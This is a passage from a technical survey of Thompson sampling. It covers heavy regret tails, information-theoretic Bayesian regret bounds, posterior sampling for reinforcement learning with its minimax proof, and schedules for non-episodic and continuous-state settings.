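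In *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited*, Perneczky, Abeille and Janz (2026) report that both earlier attempts to prove such a bound for Thompson sampling contain errors. They prove one for an agent that warms up by repeatedly taking the action it knows least about, then samples from a widened distribution. The warm-up can be long if some rewards are very rare, and they don't know whether a similar agent could do without it.

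### Unlucky runs

Expected regret is an average over many runs, but a hospital runs a particular trial only once. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that every algorithm that achieves the Lai-Robbins constant, including Thompson sampling, has a heavy tail of bad runs. With normally distributed rewards, the probability of losing more than $x$ is roughly $1/x$ for $x$ from a small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$, so in that range a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

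For two arms with a gap of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, Fan and Glynn's formulas give a typical run a regret of about 28 after a million rounds, give or take 10. But the expected *square* of the regret grows at least about as fast as $T$, because a few runs have enormous losses.

In these runs, the best arm usually does poorly in its first few trials by bad luck, and the agent then rarely tries it again. About $\ln T$ unusually low rewards are enough to make the agent lose an amount proportional to $T$ in this way, and the probability of getting them is about one over a power of $T$. The agent could also lose that much by overestimating a bad arm, but that arm would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a number of trials proportional to $T$, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn confirmed that in runs with very large regret, the agent's estimates of the bad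 arms are still accurate.

The arms with rates 0.6 and 0.5 show how heavy the tail is. Once the agent knows the worse arm well, its draws for that arm stay close to 0.5. If the best arm has failed all its trials, each further failure halves its chance of a draw above 0.5 and so doubles the wait. The probability of this record falls to 0.4 of what it was. Doubling the loss therefore makes it only 2.5 times as rare, which means that the probability of losing more than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1.32}$. Fan and Glynn's general formula gives the same exponent:

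$$\frac{\ln(1-\theta_1)}{\ln(1-\theta_2)} = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln 0.5} \approx 1.32$$

This is lighter than $1/x$, but the exponent approaches 1 as the two rates get closer. Fan and Glynn proved that Thompson sampling's tail is at least this heavy and KL-UCB's is exactly this heavy. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extended the KL-UCB result to rewards with any finite set of possible values, and gave upper limits on the tail for much broader classes of rewards. Nobody seems to have a matching upper limit for Thompson sampling with arms that succeed or fail.

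The remedy is to explore more than the Lai-Robbins formula requires. Fan and Glynn showed that doubling UCB's exploration makes the probability of a loss above $x$ fall at least as fast as about $1/x^2$, so a loss ten times as large becomes about a hundred times as rare. But the extra exploration raises average regret. Chapelle and Li showed the same trade-off when they explored less by narrowing the draws. Minimizing the average is probably right for an advertiser who runs thousands of small experiments, but I expect few doctors would choose that goal for a single trial of a dangerous drug.

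### Bad luck in Bayesian optimization

A different kind of bad luck can occur when the prior links the arms' rewards. In Bayesian optimization, an agent tries to maximize an unknown function, such as a material's strength as its composition varies. Its prior is often a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at different points as correlated normal variables. Thompson sampling draws a whole function from the posterior and tests the point where that function is highest.

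In this setting, UCB has regret bounds that fail with probability $\delta$ and grow only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so making $\delta$ much smaller raises the bound only a little. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling can't have such a bound in general. The counterexample has two arms. The prior for each arm's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two values is 1/2.

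Suppose both values are extremely high, with arm 1 worth about 15 and arm 2 worth at least 1 more. If the agent starts with arm 1, it soon learns that arm's value. Because of the correlation, it then expects arm 2 to be worth about 7.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.87. It will try arm 2 only if it draws a value for that arm more than eight standard deviations above this estimate, so it may never do so. Takeno and Iwazaki proved that the agent loses at least $T/2$ with probability at least $c/T^{17}$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

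At a million rounds, $1/T^{17}$ is $10^{-102}$. This is only a lower limit on the probability, but Takeno and Iwazaki say it need not mean the method is unstable in practice. The example matters mainly because it rules out a kind of proof. They also improved Thompson sampling's guarantee so that it grows with $1/\sqrt\delta$ instead of $1/\delta$. For a 1% chance of failure, that replaces a factor of 100 with a factor of 10. They conjecture that widening the posterior would give the logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ that UCB has.

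### How often the agent picks each arm

Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, worked out what happens to the number of trials of each arm in a typical run. With normally distributed draws, the number of trials of a worse arm gets close, in relative terms, to

$$\frac{2\sigma^2\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.1, this is about 691 in a million rounds, close to the 677 for the arms with rates 0.6 and 0.5. So the Lai-Robbins formula describes typical runs of this algorithm as well as the average.

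This can change if the agent's draws come from another distribution. Han showed that if very high draws are rare enough, the typical number of trials of the worse arms can grow arbitrarily slowly. Almost every run then looks better than the Lai-Robbins formula seems to allow, but a few runs that try the worse arms very often can make the average far higher. Someone comparing such algorithms on a few hundred simulated runs could easily miss these rare runs and pick the wrong algorithm.

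If two or more arms are tied for best, the share of trials that each one gets stays random, however long the experiment runs. One experiment with two equally good treatments might give most patients the first, and a repeat might give most of them the second. This leaves no patient worse off, but it makes the estimated averages less reliable. An arm that starts badly gets fewer further trials, so later results do less to correct its average.

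In Han's simulations of two tied arms under Thompson sampling, a standard 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the true mean between 5% and 10% of the time, rather than the expected 2.5%. Han corrects this by simulating the correct distribution and building the interval from it, which restores the intended coverage but requires knowing how many arms are tied.

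## Why does the loss depend on how uncertain the agent is?

An agent that is 90% sure which of ten arms is best should lose less than one that has no idea, but a bound such as $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ is the same for both. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a bound on Bayesian regret that shrinks with the agent's initial uncertainty. Under Thompson sampling, whenever the expected loss in a round is large, the agent also expects to learn a lot about which action is best. It has a limited amount of uncertainty to resolve, so large losses can't go on for long.

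### Entropy and mutual information

Write $A^*$ for the best action, which the agent doesn't know, and $p_a$ for the agent's current probability that action $a$ is the best. The entropy of $A^*$ measures how uncertain the agent is:

$$H(A^*) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain which action is best, and reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when all $K$ actions are equally likely to be best. For ten actions, the maximum is 2.30. If the agent gives one action a 90% chance of being best and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is 0.54. In the example with two treatments, where B has a 17.6% chance of being better, the entropy is 0.465.

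The loss depends only on uncertainty about *which action is best*. The commuter whose two routes share a bridge may not know how long either takes, but knows that the first is faster, so the entropy of the best action is zero.

The mutual information between $A^*$ and an observation $Y$ is the average drop in entropy that the observation causes:

$$I(A^*;Y) = H(A^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(A^* \mid Y)\big]$$

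One more success on treatment B would raise the chance that B is better to 27% and the entropy to 0.588. A failure would lower them to 8% and 0.271. The two results are equally likely, so the entropy after the trial averages 0.430, and the trial provides 0.035 nats of information on average. A trial of treatment A provides only 0.005, because A has already been tried more often.

### Two draws from the same distribution

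The whole argument rests on probability matching. Given the history so far, the agent's choice $A_t$ and the true best action have the same distribution:

$$P(A_t = a \mid \text{history}) = P(A^* = a \mid \text{history}) = p_a$$

The two are also independent, because the agent makes its draw without any further knowledge of the truth. The expected regret in a round, $r_t$, is the average reward of $A^*$ minus the average reward of $A_t$. Both averages use the weights $p_a$, so

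$$r_t = \sum_a p_a\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_a \mid A^*=a] - \mathbb{E}[\theta_a]\big)$$

The difference in brackets is how much the agent's estimate of an action would rise if it learned that action was best. In the example, A's estimate would rise from 0.75 to 0.77, and B's from 0.50 to 0.78. Weighting these increases by 82.4% and 17.6% gives an expected loss of 0.066 recoveries on the next patient.

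The expected loss is therefore large only if knowing the best action would change what rewards the agent expects. In that case, the rewards are also evidence about which action is best, so the agent can expect to learn from them. By contrast, a greedy agent stuck on a familiar arm can expect to lose reward every round while learning almost nothing.

### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information the agent expects to gain about the best action:

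$$\Gamma_t = \frac{r_t^2}{I_t\big(A^*;(A_t,Y_t)\big)}$$

The subscript on $I_t$ means that the calculation uses the agent's beliefs at the start of round $t$. In the example, the expected information is $0.824 \times 0.0047 + 0.176 \times 0.0355$, or about 0.0101, so the ratio is $0.066^2/0.0101$, or about 0.43.

For $K$ actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is never more than $K/2$, whatever the agent believes. To prove this, write $\delta_{ab}$ for the change in the agent's estimate of action $a$ if it learned that action $b$ was the best. Then

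$$r_t^2 = \Big(\sum_a p_a\delta_{aa}\Big)^2 \le K\sum_a p_a^2\,\delta_{aa}^2 \le K\sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\,\delta_{ab}^2 \le \frac{K}{2}\, I_t$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum of $K$ numbers is at most $K$ times the sum of their squares. The second holds because it only adds more squares, which can't be negative. The third uses Pinsker's inequality. If learning that $b$ is best changes the expected reward of $a$ by $\delta_{ab}$, the relative entropy between the new and old reward distributions is at least $2\delta_{ab}^2$. The average of these relative entropies, with weights $p_a p_b$, is the mutual information. The factor $p_b$ is the chance that $b$ is best, and $p_a$ is the chance that the agent tries $a$, which probability matching makes equal to the chance that $a$ is best.

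### From one round to the total

In every round, then, $r_t \le \sqrt{(K/2)\,I_t}$. Adding up the rounds and applying Cauchy-Schwarz again gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t \le \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T I_t} \le \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,H(A^*)\,T}$$

The last step holds because $I_t$ is the expected drop in entropy in round $t$. Entropy starts at $H(A^*)$ and can't fall below zero, so the expected drops can't add up to more than $H(A^*)$. A similar argument can bound how often an agent defers to a mentor.

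With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and every arm equally likely to be best, the bound is $\sqrt{5 \times 2.30 \times 10{,}000}$, or about 339. If the prior gives one arm a 90% chance of being best and splits the rest evenly among the others, the bound is about 165. At 99% it is about 62. Data from before the first round also lowers the bound by reducing uncertainty about the best arm. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, proved that seeing an expert's results in advance reduces the entropy in the bound by the amount of information those results give about the best action.

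The actual regret can be far below 339. Russo and Van Roy cite a result by Bubeck and Liu that for some prior, every policy loses at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$, which is about 16 here. Bubeck and Liu also proved that Thompson sampling never loses more than $14\sqrt{KT}$ on average. That bound has no logarithm, but its large constant makes it weaker than the bound that gave 339 until there are about $10^{170}$ arms.

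An upper bound that grows with entropy only limits the loss, so showing that uncertainty reduces reward requires a lower bound. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves that under the hardest prior with a given entropy, every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{KT\,H(A^*)/\ln K}$. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than Russo and Van Roy's upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, about 1.5 for ten arms.

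Qu and colleagues state the bound without $T$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sum of $r_t^2$ over all future rounds is on average at most $(K/2)H(A^*)$, which is 11.5 for ten equally likely arms. So however long the experiment lasts, the average number of rounds with an expected loss of 0.1 or more is at most about 1,150.

If the agent sees each patient's type before choosing a treatment, it has to learn a rule that gives the best treatment for each type. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the argument to this case. The entropy of the best rule can be as high as the number of types times $\ln K$. With ten treatments and five patient types, the bound for 10,000 patients can therefore rise from 339 to about 759.

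### Actions that reveal something about each other

The factor $K/2$ covers the worst case, in which trying one action reveals nothing about the others. In the opposite case, called full feedback, the agent sees the reward every action would have given. An investor who buys one stock, for example, can see how all the others did. The ratio is then at most 1/2, however many actions there are, and the bound for ten actions that are equally likely to be best falls from 339 to 107.

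Linear bandits are in between, with a ratio of at most $d/2$ when $d$ features describe each action. To prove this, Russo and Van Roy put the numbers $\sqrt{p_a p_b}\,\delta_{ab}$ in a $K \times K$ matrix. The expected regret is the sum of the diagonal, and the information is at least twice the sum of the squared entries. For any square matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. The rank here is at most $d$, because each entry comes from multiplying an action's $d$ features by changes in the $d$ expected weights.

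With 1,000 equally promising advertisements and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 5,880 if the advertisements are unrelated, but about 588 if their expected rewards are a linear function of ten features. The only change the algorithm needs to benefit from this structure is a prior that includes it.

More detailed feedback lowers the ratio further. Suppose a fund supports 10 of 50 projects each year, and its reward is their average result. There are about 10 billion possible choices, but the reward is linear in 50 unknowns, so the ratio is at most 25. If the fund also sees the result of each project it supports, and these results are independent given the history, the ratio is at most $d/(2m^2)$ for $m$ projects out of $d$. That is 0.25 here, which makes the bound on regret a tenth as large.

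Thompson sampling chooses actions without using the ratio, whereas a related rule, information-directed sampling, sets its action probabilities to minimize the ratio in each round.

### Very many actions

If the action is a drug dose, it can take infinitely many values, and the entropy of the best dose can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. But two doses that differ by a thousandth of a milligram have almost the same effect, so the agent has little reason to learn which is better.

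Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, removed this needless precision from the bound. They divide the hypotheses into groups, so that acting optimally for one hypothesis when another in its group is true loses at most $\epsilon$ per round. If $\psi$ is the group that contains the truth, then

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(\psi)\,T} + \epsilon T$$

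where $\bar\Gamma$ limits an information ratio for learning about groups. Larger groups leave less to learn but increase $\epsilon$. The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, the study of how much information an approximate copy needs. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) likens entropy to the length of a lossless encoding and the new quantity to lossy compression.

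The agent still runs ordinary Thompson sampling. The groups appear only in the proof, which compares each round with an imaginary one in which the agent draws from at most two representative hypotheses per group. Dong and Van Roy showed that the representatives can always be chosen so that the imaginary agent learns no more about $\psi$ than the real one, and the real agent's expected regret is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the imaginary agent's.

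For linear bandits whose action and weight vectors have length at most 1, $(1/\epsilon+1)^d$ groups are enough. The bound becomes

$$d\sqrt{T\ln\!\left(3+\frac{3\sqrt{2T}}{d}\right)}$$

however many actions there are. This is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible worst-case rate. With ten features and 10,000 rounds it comes to about 1,950, so for the 1,000 advertisements the original bound of 588 is much better. If all actions are equally likely to be best, the new bound is lower only when there are more than about $10^{33}$ of them. The refinement is useful mainly for continuous choices, such as doses.

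Dong and Van Roy's proof assumed finite sets of actions and hypotheses. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) extended it to infinite and continuous sets. If the expected reward changes only gradually from one action to the next, the groups can be small neighborhoods of actions.

Grouping can't help when there are very many unrelated actions. With 10,000 such actions and 10,000 rounds, the original bound is about 21,500, more than the agent could possibly lose. Thompson sampling itself does badly here because it keeps choosing new, untested actions, as *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) points out.

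### What the average can hide

A low Bayesian regret guarantees little about an environment that the prior makes unlikely. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, note that this kind of bound allows the regret in an environment with prior probability $p$ to be as high as the Bayesian regret divided by $p$. For an environment with a 1% prior, the limit of 339 becomes 33,900, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds.

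They then worked out how the loss actually depends on the agent's uncertainty when there are two arms and two possible environments. In their example, arm 2 succeeds half the time in both environments. Arm 1 succeeds slightly more often than that in one environment and slightly less often in the other. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the agent gives that only a 1% chance. At first it tries arm 1 about once in a hundred rounds, and it learns nothing from its many trials of arm 2, because arm 2 behaves the same way in both environments.

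If the prior gives the true environment probability $p$, the worst-case regret in that environment is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. Lowering $p$ from 50% to 0.5% therefore makes the worst case about ten times as bad. But Bayesian regret multiplies the regret in this environment by $p$, so the environment's contribution is of order $\sqrt{pT}$ and becomes about ten times smaller. A confident prior helps when it is right, since the worst case is of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ as $p$ approaches 1.

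The difficulty in this example is slow learning, since the agent's probability for the true environment rarely falls far. Liu and Li proved that in the true environment, the expected value of $1/p_t$ never changes, where $p_t$ is the agent's current probability for that environment. The chance that $p_t$ ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is therefore at most 10%.

Average regret can also be low because large gains offset large losses. If the prior covers rewards that change over time, an agent can do better than the best fixed arm, which makes its regret negative. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) proves that under some priors, Thompson sampling's regret is proportional to $T$ in a constant fraction of runs, while in another constant fraction it beats the best fixed arm by an amount proportional to $T$.

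## How does it work when actions change the situation?

In an MDP, an action can affect every later reward, because it changes the state. Thompson sampling extends to this case if the agent draws a whole MDP and plans with it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards how to act in an unknown environment. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed it as a practical method. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) named it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and proved the first bound on its regret. The standard version of PSRL divides time into episodes of $H$ steps, each with a fresh start, like a series of patients who each receive $H$ months of treatment.

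### The algorithm

```
input: a prior over MDPs, the episode length H
for each episode k = 1, 2, 3, ...
    draw one MDP, M_k, from the posterior
    compute a policy π_k that is optimal for M_k
    for each step h = 1, ..., H
        observe the state s and take the action π_k(s, h)
        observe the reward and the next state
    update the posterior with everything observed
```

The simplest posterior can be computed from counts alone. Suppose moderately ill patients on a drug have improved 6 times, stayed the same 3 times and got worse once. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the three probabilities is Dirichlet(7,4,2), which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Its means are 54%, 31% and 15%, and one draw might be 61%, 22% and 17%. The agent makes a draw like this for every state and action and also draws the average rewards, which gives it one complete MDP.

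It then plans backward from the last step. If $V_h(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ at step $h$ onward, then

$$V_h(s) = \max_a\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') \Big\}, \qquad V_{H+1} = 0$$

This takes no more work than planning in an MDP the agent already knows.

Russo and colleagues point out that each episode is like one round of a bandit whose arms are policies. But even with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{120}$ (about $10^{36}$) policies, so a bandit bound that grows with the number of arms is useless. A useful bound has to account for the fact that policies share the same states.

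### Why one draw lasts a whole episode

In a bandit, the agent makes a new draw before every action. Russo and colleagues show why this fails in an MDP. Their agent starts in the middle of a long chain of states, with a reward at one end, $N$ steps away. It knows everything except which end has the reward, and gives each end a 50% chance. An episode lasts just long enough to reach one end.

Under PSRL, the agent draws "left" or "right" and walks that way for the whole episode. It either finds the reward or learns that the reward is at the other end. From the second episode on, it makes no mistakes, so its total expected regret is half of one reward.

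If the agent instead makes a new draw at every step, each draw is another coin flip, because the agent learns nothing about where the reward is by moving along the chain. It reaches an end only if all $N$ flips come out the same, which has probability $2^{1-N}$, or about once in 524,000 episodes for $N = 20$. With a vaguer prior, under which the agent also had to learn how its actions move it, drawing at every step did better than this but still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew with the length of the chain.

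Strens had already argued for keeping the same hypothesis over several steps, because the agent then explores consistently. His tests also showed that such an agent can earn points slowly at first. In a maze with 264 states, it earned 750 points in its first 20,000 steps, while an agent with a hand-designed exploration rule earned 1,508. By the eighth period of 20,000 steps, the agent that kept its hypotheses was slightly ahead, with 1,864 points against 1,856.

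### Where the lost reward comes from

Write $M^*$ for the true MDP, $\pi^*$ for its optimal policy, and $V^{\pi}_{M}$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over one episode in $M$. The regret in episode $k$ is then

$$V^{\pi^*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*} = \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi^*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}\big)}_{\text{true optimum}\,-\,\text{sampled optimum}} + \underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big)}_{\text{predicted reward}\,-\,\text{actual reward}}$$

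The sampled optimum may be too high or too low in any one episode, but the first bracket averages zero because, given the history, $M_k$ and $M^*$ have the same distribution. This removes the optimal policy, which the agent never sees, from the calculation. It leaves the difference between the reward $\pi_k$ would earn in the sampled MDP and the reward it actually earns.

Osband and colleagues then split this difference into single steps. At the first step, the sampled MDP may be wrong about the reward or about the probabilities of the next state. Any remaining difference is of the same kind, but starts from the next state, which comes from the true MDP. Repeating the argument $H$ times gives

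$$V^{\pi_k}_{M_k} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[(r_k - r_*) + \sum_{s'}\big(P_k(s') - P_*(s')\big)V_{k,h+1}(s')\Big]$$

where $r_k$, $P_k$ and $V_k$ belong to the sampled MDP, and $r_*$ and $P_*$ to the true one. Each term uses the state and action at step $h$ of the path the agent actually takes, so an error in the sampled MDP adds to this sum only if the agent goes where the error is.

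In the chain, suppose the agent samples an MDP with the reward on the left, but the reward is actually on the right. The sampled MDP predicts a reward of 1, and the agent gets 0. The whole loss comes from the final step, where the agent also learns from the missing reward that the reward is on the right. In general, large average losses require large prediction errors along the path the agent takes, and its observations there correct its beliefs.

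### The first bounds

Osband and colleagues turned this into a bound by counting visits to each state-action pair. Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the total number of steps. After $n$ visits to a pair, the error in its estimated average reward is about $1/\sqrt n$. If $SA$ pairs share $T$ visits, these errors add up to at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Errors about the next state can be $H$ times as large in their effect, because they affect all the remaining reward. The researchers also needed an extra factor of $\sqrt S$ in the proof to cover errors in many probabilities at once. The resulting bound on Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, for any prior.

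Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, removed the extra $\sqrt S$, reducing the bound to $H\sqrt{SAT}$. But their proof works only if the prior gives each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. They conjectured that the true rate was lower still, by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

That would match the minimax rate, the lowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problems of a given size. With 100 states and 20 steps per episode, the 2013 bound is about 45 times the minimax rate and the 2016 bound is about 4.5 times, ignoring constants and logarithms.

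Experiments suggested that the proofs were too pessimistic. Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which swimming left always works and earns a little, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL had a regret of 69. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar proven bound, had a regret of 1,260. UCRL2 plans for the best MDP that fits the data, which means assuming that its estimates for every state and action err in the favorable direction at once. This is very unlikely.

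Osband and Van Roy ran PSRL and UCRL2 on chains of up to 100 states, where only a policy of always heading right earns anything. PSRL learned this policy in every run. Doubling the chain's length should multiply the learning time by 32 for UCRL2, according to its proven bound, and by 8 for PSRL, according to its conjectured rate. The measured learning times grew at almost exactly these rates.

### The obstacle to a better proof

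The difficulty is in the term $\sum_{s'}(P_k(s') - P_*(s'))V_{k,h+1}(s')$. The agent computes $V_k$ from the same sampled MDP that contains $P_k$, so the values can be high for the same next states whose probabilities are too high.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Its estimate of each state's probability is typically off by about a tenth of a percentage point. If half the states, chosen in advance, have value $H$ and the rest have value 0, most of these errors cancel and the estimated average value is off by about $0.005H$. But if the states with value $H$ are the ones whose probabilities the agent overestimated, the errors add up to about $0.04H$. A proof that allows for any possible values has to cover this second case, which is where the extra factor of $\sqrt S$ comes from.

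Researchers could not reuse a bound proved for an optimistic algorithm either. Osband and Van Roy had shown that if an optimistic algorithm chooses the best MDP from a plausible set, and its regret bound is proved by the usual steps, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that bound. The optimistic algorithm UCBVI achieves the minimax rate, but its optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP, so Osband and Van Roy's result does not cover it.

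Proofs based on the information ratio bounded the ratio and the entropy separately. The two can be largest under different priors, so multiplying their limits can give a bound that is far too high. The best proof of this kind, by Moradipari and colleagues in 2023, also needed independence assumptions and a start-up period whose length depends on the prior.

### The minimax proof

In September 2026, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that PSRL reaches the minimax rate without any change to the algorithm. For $K$ episodes and any prior, up to constants and logarithms,

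$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2$$

The prior can link any part of the MDP to any other, so one observation may change the agent's beliefs about every state.

| Proof | Rules of the MDP | Prior | Main term of bound | Excess over minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | same at every step | any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2016 | same at every step | independent Dirichlet | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
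| Goo and Hong, 2026 | may differ between steps | any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | none |

The last two bounds look the same, but the 2026 proof covers a harder problem, in which the rules can differ between steps. The agent then has $H$ sets of rules to learn, which raises the minimax rate from $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

The proof compares both the sampled and the true MDP with a common empirical reference, $\hat p$, the frequencies of next states that the agent has observed. Leaving out the sums over next states, the difficult term becomes

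$$(P_k - P_*)V_k = (P_k - \hat p)V_k + (\hat p - P_*)V_* + (\hat p - P_*)(V_k - V_*)$$

where $V_*$ contains the optimal values in the true MDP. The second term on the right is easy to bound, because $V_*$ doesn't depend on the data. It is like the error of an opinion poll, which depends on the number of people asked and not on the number of possible answers.

The first term looks harder because $P_k$ and $V_k$ still depend on each other. Goo and Hong handle this with a test that applies to any MDP. An MDP passes if, using its own optimal values, the average next-state value it predicts is close to the average in the data. The true MDP almost always passes. Whether an MDP passes depends only on the MDP and the data, and given the data, the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true one. The sampled MDP therefore passes just as often, and its error is small too.

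For these two terms, the error at each step is at most about $\sqrt{\text{Var}/N}$, where Var is the variance of the next state's value and $N$ is the number of earlier visits. The variances in one episode add up to only about $H^2$, although each of the $H$ variances could be that large by itself. The reason is that an agent that has already fallen into a bad state has little more to lose in that episode. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total error is at most

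$$\sqrt{\sum \text{Var}\;\times\;\sum \frac1N} \;\approx\; \sqrt{H^2K \times SAH\ln K}$$

The second factor comes from adding $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ over the visits to each of the $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step. Apart from the logarithm, this is the minimax rate.

The third term still needs the worst-case argument with its factor of $\sqrt S$, because $V_k - V_*$ depends on the data. But this difference is small whenever the sampled MDP is nearly right. Goo and Hong proved that its total variance over an episode is at most $2H$ times the sum of the prediction errors and the regret in that episode. The factor of $\sqrt S$ therefore multiplies a quantity that shrinks as the agent learns, and it contributes only to the term $S^2AH^2$, which does not grow with $K$.

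That term can still be large. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, it is 200,000, and the main term exceeds it only after 100,000 episodes. For roughly the first 14,000 episodes, the bound is higher than the total reward the agent could earn. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which would make the bound higher.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior and find an optimal policy for the sampled MDP. Every episode must end after $H$ steps, and the next must begin in a state chosen independently of the unknown MDP. The guarantee applies only to regret averaged over the prior.

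### When there are no episodes

A power plant or a website runs continuously, so the designer has to decide when the agent should make a new draw. If it draws too often, it may never reach a distant reward, as in the chain. If it waits too long, it keeps following a policy that its data already show to be poor. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, suggest using a natural period if there is one, such as a day for the power plant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a period of around 100 steps is reasonable, because later rewards count for little.

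Another option is to make a new draw whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. UCRL2 uses this schedule. On RiverSwim without resets, PSRL with the same schedule had a regret of 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2. But the length of an episode then depends on what happens during it, so the sampled and true optimal values may no longer cancel.

Osband and Van Roy found this mistake in a published proof and gave a simple counterexample. It has one state and one action, and the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent makes a new draw as soon as it gets a reward, or after 1,000 steps without one. An error therefore lasts one step if the agent draws 0 when the truth is 1, but 1,000 steps if it draws 1 when the truth is 0. Each case has probability 1/4, so over 1,000 steps the sampled values add up to about 250 more than the true ones on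 average. The agent loses nothing, since it has only one action, but the example shows that the step in the proof was invalid.

In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017) repaired the argument by adding a second rule. The agent also makes a new draw once the current episode is one step longer than the previous one. This limits the length of each episode to a number the agent knows when it makes the draw. In the proof, they replace the actual length with this limit. The optimal values then cancel again, and the replacement adds at most one unit of regret per episode.

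The agent goes through at most $\sqrt{2SAT\ln T}$ episodes, or about 1,490 in 10,000 steps with 6 states and 2 actions. The Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms, where $H$ is now a bound on how much the starting state can matter in the long run. The proof assumes that the agent can always get back to any state that matters, so no mistake is permanent.

Under other schedules, the agent makes a new draw only when the system reaches a particular state. The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014) makes a new draw when the system returns to a state that it keeps revisiting under every policy. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the two rules of Ouyang and colleagues to systems with infinitely many states. When a new draw is due under either rule, the agent waits until the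 system returns to its zero state.

### Continuous states

A robot arm has infinitely many possible positions, so a bound that grows with the number of states is useless for it. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy proved bounds for PSRL that depend instead on the complexity of the set of possible MDPs.

For robots and similar systems, the prior is often a Gaussian process over the function $f$ that gives the next state before noise is added. The agent draws a whole function, plans as if it were true, and follows the plan for an episode. Normally distributed noise can push the system arbitrarily far away, so the region the agent might have to learn about is unbounded. Many earlier proofs did not handle this properly.

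*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the states the agent visits stay within a distance that grows only logarithmically with time. It then derives a Bayesian regret of order $H\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\gamma_T$ is the information the agent expects to gain about $f$ in $T$ steps. Smoother functions are easier to learn and have a smaller $\gamma_T$. The proof assumes that the agent knows the reward function and the noise level, and that it can plan optimally for whatever function it draws, which is difficult for a real robot.

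### Sampling values instead of MDPs

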